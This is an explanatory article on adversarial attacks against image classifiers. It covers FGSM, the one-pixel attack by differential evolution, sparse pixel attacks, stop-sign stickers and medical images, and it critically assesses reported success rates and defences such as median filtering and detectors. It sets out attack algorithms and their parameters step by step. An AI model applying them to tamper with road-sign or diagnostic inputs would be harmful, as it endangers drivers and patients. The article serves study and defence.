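# One-pixel attacks and stop-sign stickers: how small changes mislead image classifiers, and what this means for driving

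## How an image classifier turns pixels into a label, and how small changes mislead it

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "truck" or "stop sign". Good classifiers make few mistakes on ordinary photographs, but a change that would not mislead a person can often make the label wrong. The change can be as small as one pixel in a digital file, and it can be a few printed stickers on a real road sign. Researchers call an input deliberately changed in this way an *adversarial example*, and the change itself a *perturbation*.

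Much of the concern is about cars, because many use a camera to read road signs. Carlini and Wagner (2016) warned in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that an attacker might use adversarial examples to make a self-driving car take unwanted actions. Whether a wrong label would lead to such an action also depends on many other parts of the driving system. The classifier is still the place to start, because attacks on the later parts build on attacks against it.

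### From pixels to scores

A colour image is a grid of pixels, each with three values, for red, green and blue. In an ordinary file each value is a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers usually rescale to between 0 and 1. An image of 32 by 32 pixels is therefore a list of 3,072 numbers, 1,024 for each colour. The list doesn't mark where the object ends and the background begins.

Most classifiers in this field are convolutional neural networks. Their design relies on the fact that nearby pixels are usually related, which the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) states at the start of its chapter on them. The basic part is a filter, a small square of weights. The network lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the weight on top of it, adds up the products, and writes the sum into a new grid. It then moves the filter along and repeats these steps.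 A filter with positive weights on its left side and negative weights on its right gives a large sum where a bright area lies to the left of a dark one, so its grid is a map of vertical edges. The next layer applies its own filters to the maps from the first. After several layers, the values depend on large parts of the image and respond to shapes and whole objects.

*Man vs. Computer*, by Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, describes the winning entry in a 2011 contest on classifying German road signs. One network in that entry takes an image of a sign scaled to 48 by 48 pixels. A hundred filters of 7 by 7 turn the image into a hundred maps of 42 by 42, and a "pooling" step halves each side by keeping only the largest value in every 2 by 2 block. Two more rounds of filtering and pooling leave 250 maps of 3 by 3. A layer of 300 units combines these, and a last layer gives 43 numbers, one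 for each type of sign.

A training program sets the network's weights. It shows the network labelled images and computes a *loss*, a number that is high when the correct label gets a low score. It then computes the gradient of the loss, which is how the loss would change with a slight change in each weight, and shifts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. Many attacks use the same calculation but keep the weights fixed and change the pixels.

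The raw numbers from the last layer are the *logits*. A function called softmax turns them into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit for label $i$ and $p_i$ is its score. Suppose a network with three labels gives logits of 4 for "stop", 2 for "yield" and 1 for "speed limit". The softmax scores are then about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the classifier returns "stop". The top score, which people often read as the network's confidence, is a poor guide to whether the label is right, as the error figures below show.

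Each image of a given size is a point in a space with one axis per number, so a small colour picture needs 3,072 axes. The classifier divides this space into regions, one for each label, though a region may be in many pieces. The *decision boundary* is the surface between regions, where two labels tie for the highest score. A perturbation moves the point. The attacker only needs some other label to score higher than "stop", which can happen while the score for "stop" is still above zero.

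### Kinds of attack, and what a success rate counts

A *targeted* attack aims for one chosen wrong label, such as "speed limit 45" for a stop sign, while an *untargeted* attack succeeds with any wrong label. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so the untargeted success rate on the same pictures can't be lower. *Defenses Against Multi-Sticker Physical Domain Attacks on Classifiers* (2021) reports results for photographs of road signs with stickers of a known design. The classifier gave the targeted label in 95.6% of the images and a wrong label in all of them.

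Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A *white-box* attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. A *black-box* attacker gets at most the model's outputs. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) distinguishes black-box attacks that use the model's scores from harder ones that use only the final label. A *transfer attack* requires neither weights nor outputs, because the attacker computes the perturbation on their own model and hopes that it also works on the target.

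Most of the early work is white-box, including the best-known stop-sign experiment, which Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) described in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They justified using a white-box attack partly by arguing that an attacker could closely approximate a car's model through reverse engineering. They did not test this assumption about production cars, and they had built the road-sign classifiers they attacked themselves.

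The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts that give the wrong output the attacker wanted. What counts as an attempt varies between papers. Eykholt and colleagues report that black and white stickers on a stop sign succeeded in 100% of still images from the laboratory, and that the same kind of attack succeeded in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. Neither figure is the share of drives in which the attack succeeds. A car films a sign many times as it approaches, so even with a success rate of 84.8% across frames, almost every approach could contain some correct readings.

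An attack's success rate also depends on which images are counted. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) counts only images that the network labelled correctly before the attack. Without that rule, the network's ordinary mistakes would count as successes. If a classifier is right 80% of the time, an untargeted attack "succeeds" on the other 20% without changing anything. The "fooling ratio" defined in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (Akhtar and Mian, 2018) is instead the percentage of images whose label changes at all.

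An attack's success rate applies only to the trained network on which it was measured. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* (2024) reports drive-through tests of altered stop signs. For one network design, a conspicuous perturbation had a success rate of 0% when the network was trained with US signs and 100% when it was trained with German ones.

### Measuring the size of a change

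Calling a perturbation small requires a measure of its size, and three are common. Let $d_i$ be the change in the $i$-th number of the image.

- $L_0$ is the number of pixels that change, however large each change is.
- $L_2$ is the ordinary straight-line distance, $\sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2}$.
- $L_\infty$ ("L-infinity") is the largest single change, $\max_i |d_i|$.

Take a grey image of 3 by 3 pixels, all at brightness 0.5, and change it in two ways.

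| Change | $L_0$ | $L_2$ | $L_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre pixel from 0.5 to 1.0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All nine pixels from 0.5 to 0.6 | 9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The second change is nine times as large as the first when measured by $L_0$, but a fifth as large by $L_\infty$. Whether a change counts as small therefore depends on the measure, and a defence against one kind of small change may not work against another. Carlini and Wagner, who built attacks for $L_0$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$, say that none of these measures matches human perception perfectly.

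$L_0$ is usually called a norm, but it isn't one in the strict mathematical sense. Doubling every change should double a norm, but it doesn't affect the number of changed pixels. In a colour image, Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colour values changes. Some other papers count each colour value separately, and Croce and colleagues warn that results under the two conventions are not directly comparable.

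### The first adversarial examples and the fast gradient sign method

People were evading machine-learning systems well before deep learning. *Adversarial Examples* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2017) traces the history back to spam filters, which senders got past by adding characters to their emails. It also describes how Biggio and colleagues used gradients to attack simple classifiers, including one small neural network, on handwritten digits. A person could easily see the changes to those digits.

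In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took a trained network $f$, an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, and looked for the smallest perturbation $r$, measured by the $L_2$ norm, such that $f(x+r) = l$, with all pixel values staying between 0 and 1. This problem is too hard to solve exactly for a deep network, so they approximated the solution. They used a standard optimisation routine to minimise a weighted sum of the size of $r$ and the loss for the label $l$, and searched for the weighting that gave the smallest $r$ that worked. For every network and every image they tried, they found an adversarial example that was hard to tell from the original by eye. AlexNet, which had made convolutional networks famous the year before, labelled one set of these altered pictures "ostrich". Over 64 examples, the average distortion was about 0.0065 on the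 scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

The direction of a change to an image matters far more than its size, as a comparison on handwritten digits shows. Random noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits still left about half of them correctly classified. Perturbations roughly a sixteenth as strong, but computed for the particular network, brought accuracy to zero.

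Szegedy and colleagues also found that adversarial examples made for one network can mislead another, which is the basis of transfer attacks. They trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of the digit data and computed adversarial examples against the first. The second network misclassified only 5.9% of them. When the researchers enlarged the perturbations by more than half, the figure rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of equal strength.

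Their search was slow. A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM):

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $J$ is the loss, $\theta$ the weights of the network, $y$ the correct label and $\nabla_x$ the gradient with respect to the pixel values. The gradient for a pixel value is positive if raising that value would raise the loss, and negative if it would lower the loss. FGSM keeps only this sign and moves every value by the same amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss, so values with gradients of 0.8 and 0.02 both go up by $\epsilon$. The change to the image has an $L_\infty$ size of $\epsilon$ and affects nearly every pixel. For a targeted version, the attacker computes the loss for the wanted label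 and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

On handwritten digits with $\epsilon = 0.25$, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. On small colour photographs with $\epsilon = 0.1$, a convolutional network misclassified 87.15%, with an average confidence of 96.6%. On large photographs, Goodfellow and colleagues could change a label with an $\epsilon$ of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can store. They took the success of such a crude method as evidence that networks respond almost linearly to their inputs.

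FGSM is fast, but it does not find the smallest perturbation that works. Its usual successor, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many small steps of the same kind and pulls the image back within the limit whenever the total change exceeds it. Yan and Yin describe PGD as the de facto choice among gradient-based attacks.

### Four collections of images

The handwritten digits in the early experiments come from a public dataset called MNIST. Four other public datasets matter more for single-pixel and sticker attacks. Two contain general photographs and two contain road signs.

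| Dataset | Content | Labels | Number of images | Size in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Animals and vehicles | 10 | 60,000 | 32 × 32 |
| ImageNet (contest version) | Photographs of all kinds | 1,000 | 1,281,167 for training, 150,000 for validation and testing | Varies; often resized to 224 × 224 |
| LISA | US road signs | 47 | 7,855 marked signs in 6,610 video frames | Signs from 6 × 6 to 167 × 168 |
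| GTSRB | German road signs | 43 | 51,840 | Signs from 15 × 15 to 222 × 193 |

Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists ten labels: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The dataset's images are so small that one pixel is about 0.1% of an image, which matters a great deal for pixel attacks. The same share of a 224 by 224 ImageNet image, which has 50,176 pixels, is about 50 pixels. The ImageNet figures come from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* by Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), who ran the yearly contest that made the dataset a standard.

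The two collections of road signs came from cameras on the road, so many of the signs are blurred, dark or far away. UC San Diego's *LISA Traffic Sign Dataset* is the smaller, and experiments on attacks tend to use only part of it. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019) used the 16 sign types with the best images, with 3,509 images for training and 1,148 for validation, all shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. Following Eykholt and colleagues, the researchers tested stop-sign attacks on 40 images, so each image changes the success rate by 2.5 percentage points.

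GTSRB, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, is larger, but its images are not independent. Stallkamp and colleagues took 30 from each pass of the car by a sign, so the 51,840 images show only about 1,700 physical signs. In their contest, the winning group of networks labelled 99.46% of the test images correctly, compared with 99.22% for the best human participant and 98.84% for the average one. The images were already cropped around the sign, so the networks did not have to find it first, as a *detector*, a model that finds and labels the objects in a whole scene, would.

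### Two ways to limit the attacker

FGSM spreads a faint change over the whole picture, which makes it of little use against a physical road sign. Eykholt and colleagues point out that a camera may not pick up such slight changes, and that an attacker can't control the trees and sky behind the sign. Croce and colleagues describe a family of *sparse* attacks, which alter only a small part of the image but can change it by any amount within the range of valid colours.

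One way to define "a small part" is to cap $L_0$. The attacker may then change up to $k$ pixels anywhere in the image, to any colour, and the pixels need not be adjacent. With $k = 1$, this is the one-pixel attack. It requires access to the digital image, because an attacker can't alter a single pixel of a photograph that a moving camera hasn't taken yet.

The other way is to confine the change to one region and let every pixel inside it take any value. When computing the perturbation, the attacker multiplies it by a mask, a grid with ones inside the region and zeros everywhere else. The result is an *adversarial patch*. It is a large change by $L_0$, since a 20 by 20 patch covers 400 pixels, though that is under 1% of a 224 by 224 picture. But the region can lie on the surface of the object, and the mask can have any outline, so Eykholt and colleagues shaped theirs to look like graffiti,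 printed the result and stuck it on a stop sign.

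## The one-pixel attack

Changing a single pixel is the smallest possible change under $L_0$. *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) measured how often such a change makes a classifier give a wrong label. The attack is black-box and uses only the scores the classifier returns.

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan had already changed single pixels in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2017), as the starting point for an attack that altered about 30 of the 1,024 pixels in a small picture. According to Su and colleagues, the earlier paper did not systematically measure how often changing one pixel was enough to mislead the classifier.

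### The problem and the size of the search

Let $x$ be the image, $e$ the perturbation and $f_{adv}$ the network's score for the wrong label that the attacker wants. The attacker's problem is then

$$\max_{e}\ f_{adv}(x+e)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|e\|_0\le 1$$

(The paper prints "less than 1", which would rule out any change.) For an untargeted attack, the attacker can instead make the score for the correct label as low as possible.

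A CIFAR-10 image can be represented as a point in a space with 3,072 axes, one for each color value of each pixel. Changing one pixel can move the point a long way, but only along the three axes for that pixel's red, green and blue values. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves the point a short way along nearly every axis.

A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, and each can take 256 × 256 × 256, or about 16.8 million, colours. That makes about 17 billion possible one-pixel changes. A computer that classified 10,000 images a second would need about 20 days to try them all on one image.

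Gradients are less useful here than for FGSM. They describe only the effect of slight changes, but the best one-pixel change is often large, and the score may rise and fall along the way. Su and colleagues therefore chose a search method that needs no gradients.

### Differential evolution, step by step

The attack uses *differential evolution*, a general technique for finding good solutions by combining and comparing earlier ones.

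1. The program creates 400 random candidates. Each is a list of five numbers, $(x, y, R, G, B)$, which give the position of a pixel and its new colour.
2. For each candidate, the program changes that pixel in a copy of the image, runs the network on the copy and records the score for the wanted label. This score is the candidate's *fitness*.
3. For each candidate, the program makes one "child" by picking three candidates at random and combining them (the formula is below).
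4. The child competes with the candidate that has the same number in the list. The fitter of the two stays and the other disappears.
5. The program repeats steps 3 and 4 for up to 100 generations. In the targeted attacks on the first of the two CIFAR-10 test sets described below, it stopped early once the wanted label scored above 50%, since no other label could then be ahead.

The child $c$ comes from the three randomly chosen candidates $a$, $b$ and $d$:

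$$c = a + 0.5\,(b-d)$$

Su and colleagues print a plus sign where this formula has a minus, which is almost certainly a misprint. The standard method is called differential evolution because it uses a difference. A follow-up paper, *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2018), also has the plus sign, but its text describes the step as adding the scaled difference between two candidates. A plus sign would also ruin the search, because the children's numbers would on average be twice as large as their parents', and many of the positions would soon lie outside the picture.

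Here is one update with invented numbers.

| | x | y | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate $a$ | 12 | 20 | 200 | 40 | 90 |
| Candidate $b$ | 18 | 10 | 190 | 30 | 10 |
| Candidate $d$ | 14 | 16 | 110 | 70 | 50 |
| Half of $b-d$ | 2 | −3 | 40 | −20 | −20 |
| Child | 14 | 17 | 240 | 20 | 70 |

Suppose the attacker wants the label "dog" and is comparing candidate 57 with its child. If the classifier's score for "dog" is 0.08 with candidate 57 and 0.13 with the child, the child replaces the candidate. If the child's score is only 0.06, candidate 57 stays.

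At first the candidates are spread across the image, so the differences between them are large and the children land far from their parents. As the survivors gather around a few promising pixels, the differences shrink and the search becomes finer without anyone setting the step size. Because each child can replace only one candidate, the offspring of a single good candidate can't replace the whole population at once, and the search continues in several regions.

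Most versions of differential evolution also include *crossover*, in which some of the child's numbers are copied from the candidate it will be compared with. Su and colleagues left crossover out of the one-pixel attack. In the 2018 paper, they describe versions that cross over the position, the colour or both.

With 400 candidates and 100 generations, a full search needs about 40,000 sets of scores from the network. It tests roughly one in 430,000 of the possible one-pixel changes.

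### Results on CIFAR-10, and why "about 70%" is too high

Su and colleagues attacked three kinds of convolutional network, called AllConv, Network in Network and VGG16, on two versions of the CIFAR-10 test images.

The first version came from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. The researchers found that some of its 300,000 images were blurred, rotated or clipped, or had a few bad pixels. They picked 500 at random for each network and kept those the network already got wrong. For every image they ran nine targeted attacks, one for each of the other labels, and counted the untargeted attack as a success if at least one of the nine worked.

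The second version was the original CIFAR-10 test set. This time the attacks used only images that the network had classified correctly, 500 for an untargeted attack and 300 for targeted ones. The targeted searches were smaller, with 300 candidates and 50 generations.

| | AllConv | Network in Network | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle images, untargeted | 68.71% | 72.85% | 63.53% |
| Kaggle images, targeted | 19.82% | 23.15% | 17.09% |
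| Kaggle images, random changes | 49.70% | 41.72% | 15.57% |
| Original images, untargeted | 22.60% | 35.20% | 31.40% |
| Original images, targeted | 3.56% | 4.93% | 6.00% |

The common claim that one pixel fools a network about 70% of the time comes from the 68.36% in the abstract, which is the average of the three untargeted results on Kaggle images. The claim still circulates. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) gives early success rates of up to 68% on CIFAR-10. The second test directly measured how often one pixel turns a correct answer into a wrong one, and its average is about 30%. Most people who hear the higher figure will assume it measures the same thing.

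The images the networks had already misclassified explain only part of the gap. AllConv classified 86.94% of the Kaggle images correctly before the attack, so it got about 13% wrong. Even if the attack succeeded on all of these, it must also have succeeded on about 64% of the images AllConv had classified correctly, far more than the 22.60% in the second test.

The noise in the Kaggle images probably matters more. Su and colleagues say that the networks were more accurate and more confident on the original images, which makes an attack harder. They also made small changes to AllConv and Network in Network between the two tests, so the images may not explain all of the difference for those two networks. But they mention no such change to VGG16, and the attack's success rate against it still fell by half.

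The results for random changes also suggest that the Kaggle images were unusually fragile. For this baseline, the researchers tried changing a random pixel to a random colour, up to 100 times per image. If 100 attempts are enough to change AllConv's label for half of the images, many of those images must already have been close to a decision boundary. However, the paper also reports 80,000 evaluations for both methods, which matches neither the 100 attempts nor the 40,000 evaluations of a full search by differential evolution. Either way, differential evolution did much better on VGG16, where random changes rarely worked.

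A later experiment supports the lower figure. In *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, Vargas and Su (2019) used the same search settings against a ResNet, a deeper type of network, and counted only images that it had classified correctly. The attack succeeded in 318 of 1,000 trials, close to the 30% average. The experiment tested a new network, but it is not independent because Vargas and Su were two of the three original researchers.

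### Which pixels and labels are vulnerable

Vargas and Su also tested how much the position of the pixel matters. They took perturbations that had worked and applied the same change of colour at a different position. At a random position it almost never worked. At one of the eight neighbouring pixels it worked far more often, and the rate was similar across networks. Neighbouring pixels pass through many of the same filters, so Vargas and Su place the weakness in small areas of the image, and not in individual pixels. The successful changes tended to be near the centre of the picture, where the object usually is. (The same paper introduces "propagation maps", which trace the effect of the change from layer to layer.)

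Some wrong labels were much easier to reach than others. In the tests by Su and colleagues, changing one pixel often made a network label a cat as a dog, but hardly ever as an automobile. For most pairs of labels, the attack worked about equally well in both directions, but there were exceptions. On the original images, for example, ships were mislabeled as airplanes far more often than airplanes as ships. For one Kaggle picture of a dog, the researchers found a separate one-pixel change for each of the nine other labels. Few pictures were this vulnerable, and on the original images fewer than one in 16 attempts at a chosen label succeeded, even on VGG16, the most vulnerable of the three networks to targeted attacks.

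The attack changes only one pixel, but that change can be large enough to see. On the Kaggle images, the pixel's red, green and blue values changed by an average of 123 to 145, depending on the network, or about half the full range of 255. In their 2018 paper, Su and colleagues concede that a single pixel can be hard to hide because the whole change is concentrated in it.

The attack also needs many queries. On the Kaggle images, it averaged 12,400 evaluations per adversarial image for Network in Network, 16,000 for AllConv and 20,000 for VGG16. An attacker could run that many on their own computer. A commercial service that charges for each query, or that returns a label without scores, would be much harder to attack.

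### One pixel in a larger photograph

Su and colleagues also tried the attack on AlexNet, using ImageNet photographs. They resized each photograph to 227 by 227 pixels, which gives 51,529 positions and a search space about 50 times as large as for CIFAR-10. They kept the same number of candidates and generations because of limited time.

The attack succeeded on 16.04% of 150 images, or about 24 pictures. With so few images, the true rate could plausibly be from about 11% to 23%. AlexNet's confidence in its new answer was typically low, with an average score of only 22.91% for the top wrong label. This is partly because the search tried only to lower the score of the correct label, not to raise the score of any particular wrong one. The successful attacks took 25,600 evaluations on average.

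AlexNet was five years old by then, and its accuracy in this experiment was 57.26%, so the result is weak evidence of how stronger networks would have done. A longer search might also have found more successes. The researchers changed the picture after resizing it. An attacker who can alter only the original file has to choose a pixel whose effect survives the resizing, and Su and colleagues note that preparing the images differently could change the success rate.

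### A few more pixels, far fewer queries

The attack becomes much stronger with a few more pixels. On Kaggle images, Su and colleagues report untargeted success rates of 86.53% with three pixels and 86.34% with five. Targeted success rose from about 20% with one pixel to 40.57% with three and 44.00% with five. It is unclear whether five pixels are really no better than three for an untargeted attack, because the two tests may have used different networks. According to the text, both used AllConv, but a caption lists Network in Network for the five-pixel test.

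In the follow-up paper, Su and colleagues spread the change over five pixels and penalised strong colours in the fitness score. The average change per colour value fell to between about 15 and 23. Success rates on CIFAR-10 were 78.24% for AllConv, 72.29% for Network in Network and 61.28% for VGG16. On ImageNet, the attack changed AlexNet's label for 31.87% of the images. These figures have the same weakness as the first set of one-pixel results because they count any change from the network's original answer, even if that answer was already wrong.

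According to the same paper, an attacker must be able to change every pixel in the image to find the best single pixel to change. Someone with that access has no practical reason to change only one, so the one-pixel limit is mainly interesting as a test of the network.

*Sparse-RS*, the attack by Croce and colleagues, uses a simpler search. It keeps one candidate, a set of $k$ pixels with their colours. At each step it replaces some of those pixels with others chosen at random, and keeps the new set only if it narrows the gap between the score for the correct label and the best score for any other label. It replaces many pixels at first and only a few in later steps. Every altered pixel gets one of eight extreme colours, with red, green and blue each fully on or fully off, because larger changes should lead to success sooner.

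On 224 by 224 ImageNet pictures with $k = 50$ pixels, a VGG network misclassified 98.2% of the images and a ResNet misclassified 95.8%. These percentages include images the networks misclassified without any attack. The search had a limit of 10,000 queries per image. With 150 pixels, it succeeded on every image that the VGG network had classified correctly, using an average of 171 queries and a median of 25.

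Sparse-RS also beat the white-box attacks in the comparison, although it had no access to gradients. With 50 pixels, PGD adapted to $L_0$ reached a success rate of 87.0% on the VGG network. Croce and colleagues explain that each pixel is either chosen or not, which suits a random search better than a method that takes small continuous steps.

If the pixel could take only the eight extreme colours, the one-pixel problem would be small enough to solve by brute force. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so there would be only 8,192 possible changes, fewer than differential evolution needed to try on average. Testing them all would show whether any of them works, but it could miss an intermediate colour that does.

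*One Pixel Adversarial Attacks via Sketched Programs* (Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen, 2023) returns to changing exactly one pixel. It presents OPPSLA, a tool that generates a short program to carry out the attack. The program starts as a "sketch" with some of its conditions left blank. A random search called Metropolis–Hastings fills in the blanks. It proposes changes, keeps those that improve the program, and occasionally accepts a worse one so that it doesn't get stuck. The search runs once, and the attacker can then use the finished program on many images.

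Morshed and colleagues report that OPPSLA needed about a third as many queries as differential evolution, and that its programs transferred from a VGG-16 network to a ResNet18. They add that the programs may fit the predefined conditions too closely. Another method, RISOPA (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2024), follows the slope of the score and keeps some momentum from earlier steps. According to the review, it is up to 57 times as fast as differential evolution, with comparable success on CIFAR-10, but it needs partial access to the model.

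### High-resolution and medical images

*Scalable One-Pixel Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for High Resolution Images* (2026), by Nam, Moon and colleagues, presents OPA4HR, a method for attacking larger pictures. It estimates the slope by finite differences, making a small change, asking the network for new scores and measuring how much they moved. Morshed and colleagues report about 50.3% fewer queries against ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and VGG-16. They don't give a corresponding success rate, so it remains unclear how many large photographs one pixel can flip.

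Medical images are a more natural setting for the attack than road signs, because the classifier may receive a digital file that someone could have altered. *One Pixel Can Change the Diagnosis* (2025), by Huang, Sahel and colleagues, tested a classifier of breast ultrasound images. In their review, Morshed and colleagues report that the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 88% to 69%, so at least a fifth of its correct answers became wrong. They group two kinds of test in this result, a "blackout" of one pixel and an attack from a software library, and do not say which caused the drop.

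An earlier cancer study had a higher success rate, on much smaller images. In *One-Pixel Attack Deceives Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Cancer* (2021), Korpihalkola, Sipola and colleagues attacked a classifier that detects dividing cells in 64-by-64-pixel images of tissue. According to Morshed and colleagues, 91% of the attacks succeeded in lowering the network's confidence that such cells were present, in one example from 0.96 to 0.10. Making healthy tissue look cancerous was harder.

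Colour may also matter. According to the review, Tsai and Lin's *Medical images under tampering* (2024) found that greyscale medical images resisted one-pixel attacks better than colour ones. One likely reason is that a grey pixel has only 256 possible values, compared with 16.8 million for a colour pixel, so the attacker has far fewer options.

These rates cannot be ranked against each other because, as Morshed and colleagues warn, the studies differ in their images, networks, goals and search budgets. Of the 32 studies in their review, only four used data they consider highly diverse, and only two came with complete code.

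### The missing tests on vision transformers

Almost all of this evidence comes from convolutional networks. Many newer systems use *vision transformers*, which cut the image into square patches, turn each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and let the tokens influence each other. Morshed and colleagues found that none of their 32 studies measured whether this design resists one-pixel attacks.

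Transformers could be either more or less vulnerable to one-pixel attacks than convolutional networks. In a common design, each token represents a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, so one pixel is only 1 of 256, and the others may outweigh it. But a pixel's effect depends on the network's learned weights, which ordinary training does not limit. A transformer can also pass information between distant patches in its first layer, while a convolutional network needs several layers to carry a local change across the image.

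The review is inconsistent about vision transformers. One of its charts lists them among the networks that make natural photographs less sensitive to a single pixel, but its text says that the lack of studies should not be read as evidence of either strength or weakness. The text is right, since the chart is not based on any measurements of transformers. A simple, direct test would be to run the same attack, with the same images and number of queries, against both kinds of network.

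### One pixel on a real road sign

A physical version of the attack would need a coloured dot that covers about one pixel once the car's software has cropped and resized the sign. For a classifier that takes images of 32 by 32 pixels, a dot on a sign 75 centimetres wide would have to be about 2.3 centimetres across. It would rarely line up with the pixel grid, so its colour would usually be spread over two or four pixels and be weaker in each. Vargas and Su's tests on neighbouring pixels suggest that a slight shift need not ruin the attack, but they shifted a full-strength change in a digital image, which is an easier case.

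In their review, Morshed and colleagues report one physical test on traffic signs, with a success rate of 25% at viewing angles from 0 to 45 degrees. They attribute it to "Liu et al.", but cite a paper about depth maps and stereoscopic images. The more likely source is another entry in their reference list, *Deceiving Traffic Sign Recognition with Physical One-Pixel Attacks* (2023) by Huang, Jiang and Xia. They also do not say whether the 25% refers to photographs, signs or camera positions. The figure is not good evidence that the attack works on the road, because both its source and its meaning are unclear.

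Morshed and colleagues note that sensor noise, compression, and changes in light or viewpoint can all disrupt a single altered pixel, and that simple processing such as resizing or noise reduction can sometimes remove its effect completely. They conclude that the one-pixel attack is useful mainly for studying how sensitive a network is, and that tests of camera-based systems should include attacks that someone could carry out on a physical object.

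## Defences against changes to one or a few pixels

A one-pixel attack usually needs a large change of colour, so the altered pixel tends to differ sharply from its neighbours. Many defences use this difference to detect or remove the pixel before the image reaches the classifier. Other methods try to prove that no change to a given number of pixels, whatever it looks like, can alter the label.

### Median filtering

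A 3 by 3 median filter replaces each pixel value with the median of that value and its eight neighbours. Suppose the nine values are 50, 52, 53, 54, 55, 56, 57, 58 and 60, with 55 in the centre. The median is 55. If an attacker raises the centre to 255, the ordered list becomes 50, 52, 53, 54, 56, 57, 58, 60, 255, and the median is 56. An averaging filter would do much worse, because the mean would rise from 55 to about 77.

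Changing one value by any amount can move the median no further than the next value in the ordered list. In a smooth part of the picture, that value is very close to the median. Near a sharp edge it may be much further away, so an attacker can shift the median more.

The protection fails once most of the pixels in a window are altered. If four of the nine values are 255, the median is still one of the original values, which are at most 60 in this example, but if five are 255, the median is also 255. An attacker who may change five pixels can arrange them in a cross so that the filter outputs the attacker's colour at the centre.

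The filter also removes real detail. A line one pixel wide fills only three of the nine pixels in a window, so the filter erases it. In a 32 by 32 picture, such a line may be a bird's leg or a ship's mast.

Arvidsson, Al-Mashahedi and Boldt tested the filter on CIFAR-10 in *Evaluation of Defense Methods Against the One-Pixel Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, using the three kinds of network from the original one-pixel experiments. Their all-convolutional network labelled 801 of 1,000 images correctly, and the attack changed the label of 358 of these. The filter restored the correct label for 203 of the 358, while adding random noise to the image restored 160. So at most 646 of the 801 images had the right label after attack and filtering. The true number is probably lower, because the researchers noticed that the defences sometimes spoiled correct labels that the attack had failed to change.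 They left those cases out of their results, so the experiment doesn't show how much the filter reduces accuracy on clean images.

Adding rotated, shifted and zoomed copies of the images to the training data raised the all-convolutional network's accuracy to 85% and reduced the number of successful attacks. Adding noisy copies cut its accuracy to 49%. The best combination of defences differed between networks.

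Arvidsson and colleagues ran the attack against the unfiltered network and applied the filter afterwards. They did not try an *adaptive attack*, one designed with full knowledge of the defence. Such an attack would run the same search with the filter in place and keep only changes that survive it. In smooth areas, it would find few single-pixel changes that work, but five adjacent pixels would be a much harder test for the filter.

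### Repairing or detecting the altered pixel

A median filter can alter pixels all over an image to repair one. Chen and colleagues designed the Patch Selection Denoiser to repair only the suspicious part. They trained a network to remove random specks from pictures. Their program then compares each patch of the cleaned picture with the original, and uses the cleaned patch only where enough pixels differ strongly.

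On CIFAR-10, this method defended against 98.6% of one-pixel attacks and 97.8% of five-pixel attacks. Arvidsson and colleagues object that it degrades even images that haven't been attacked, although Chen and colleagues report almost no side effects on clean images. The tests used standard attacks, but an adaptive attacker could try to keep the number of strongly altered pixels in each patch below the threshold.

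Other methods repair images without a trained denoiser. Tso and colleagues compare each pixel with its neighbours and replace it if the difference is too large. According to Arvidsson and colleagues, this method protected 90% to 92% of images when the attacker changed between one and 15 pixels. Husnoo and Anwar use robust principal component analysis, which splits an image into a regular part and a few outliers, to find the altered pixel and restore it. Both methods depend on the altered pixel standing out, so a rule tuned to extreme values might miss the fainter five-pixel changes that Su and colleagues produced in 2018.

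A detector can instead reject the whole image. ADNet, a network trained to recognise altered images, was right more than 90% of the time on three datasets, against attacks that changed one, three and five pixels. Half of the test images had been attacked, a far higher share than most real systems would receive. Suppose a detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 10% of clean images. If one image in 1,000 is an attack, more than 99% of its alarms will be false.

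OPA2D detects an attack by attacking the image again. Arvidsson and colleagues report that a second attack tends to bring back the original label. In their tests, the method reached detection rates of up to 100% and repaired 93% to 95% of images. However, one run of the attack took about 14 seconds per image on their computer, which would be far too slow for a camera in a moving car.

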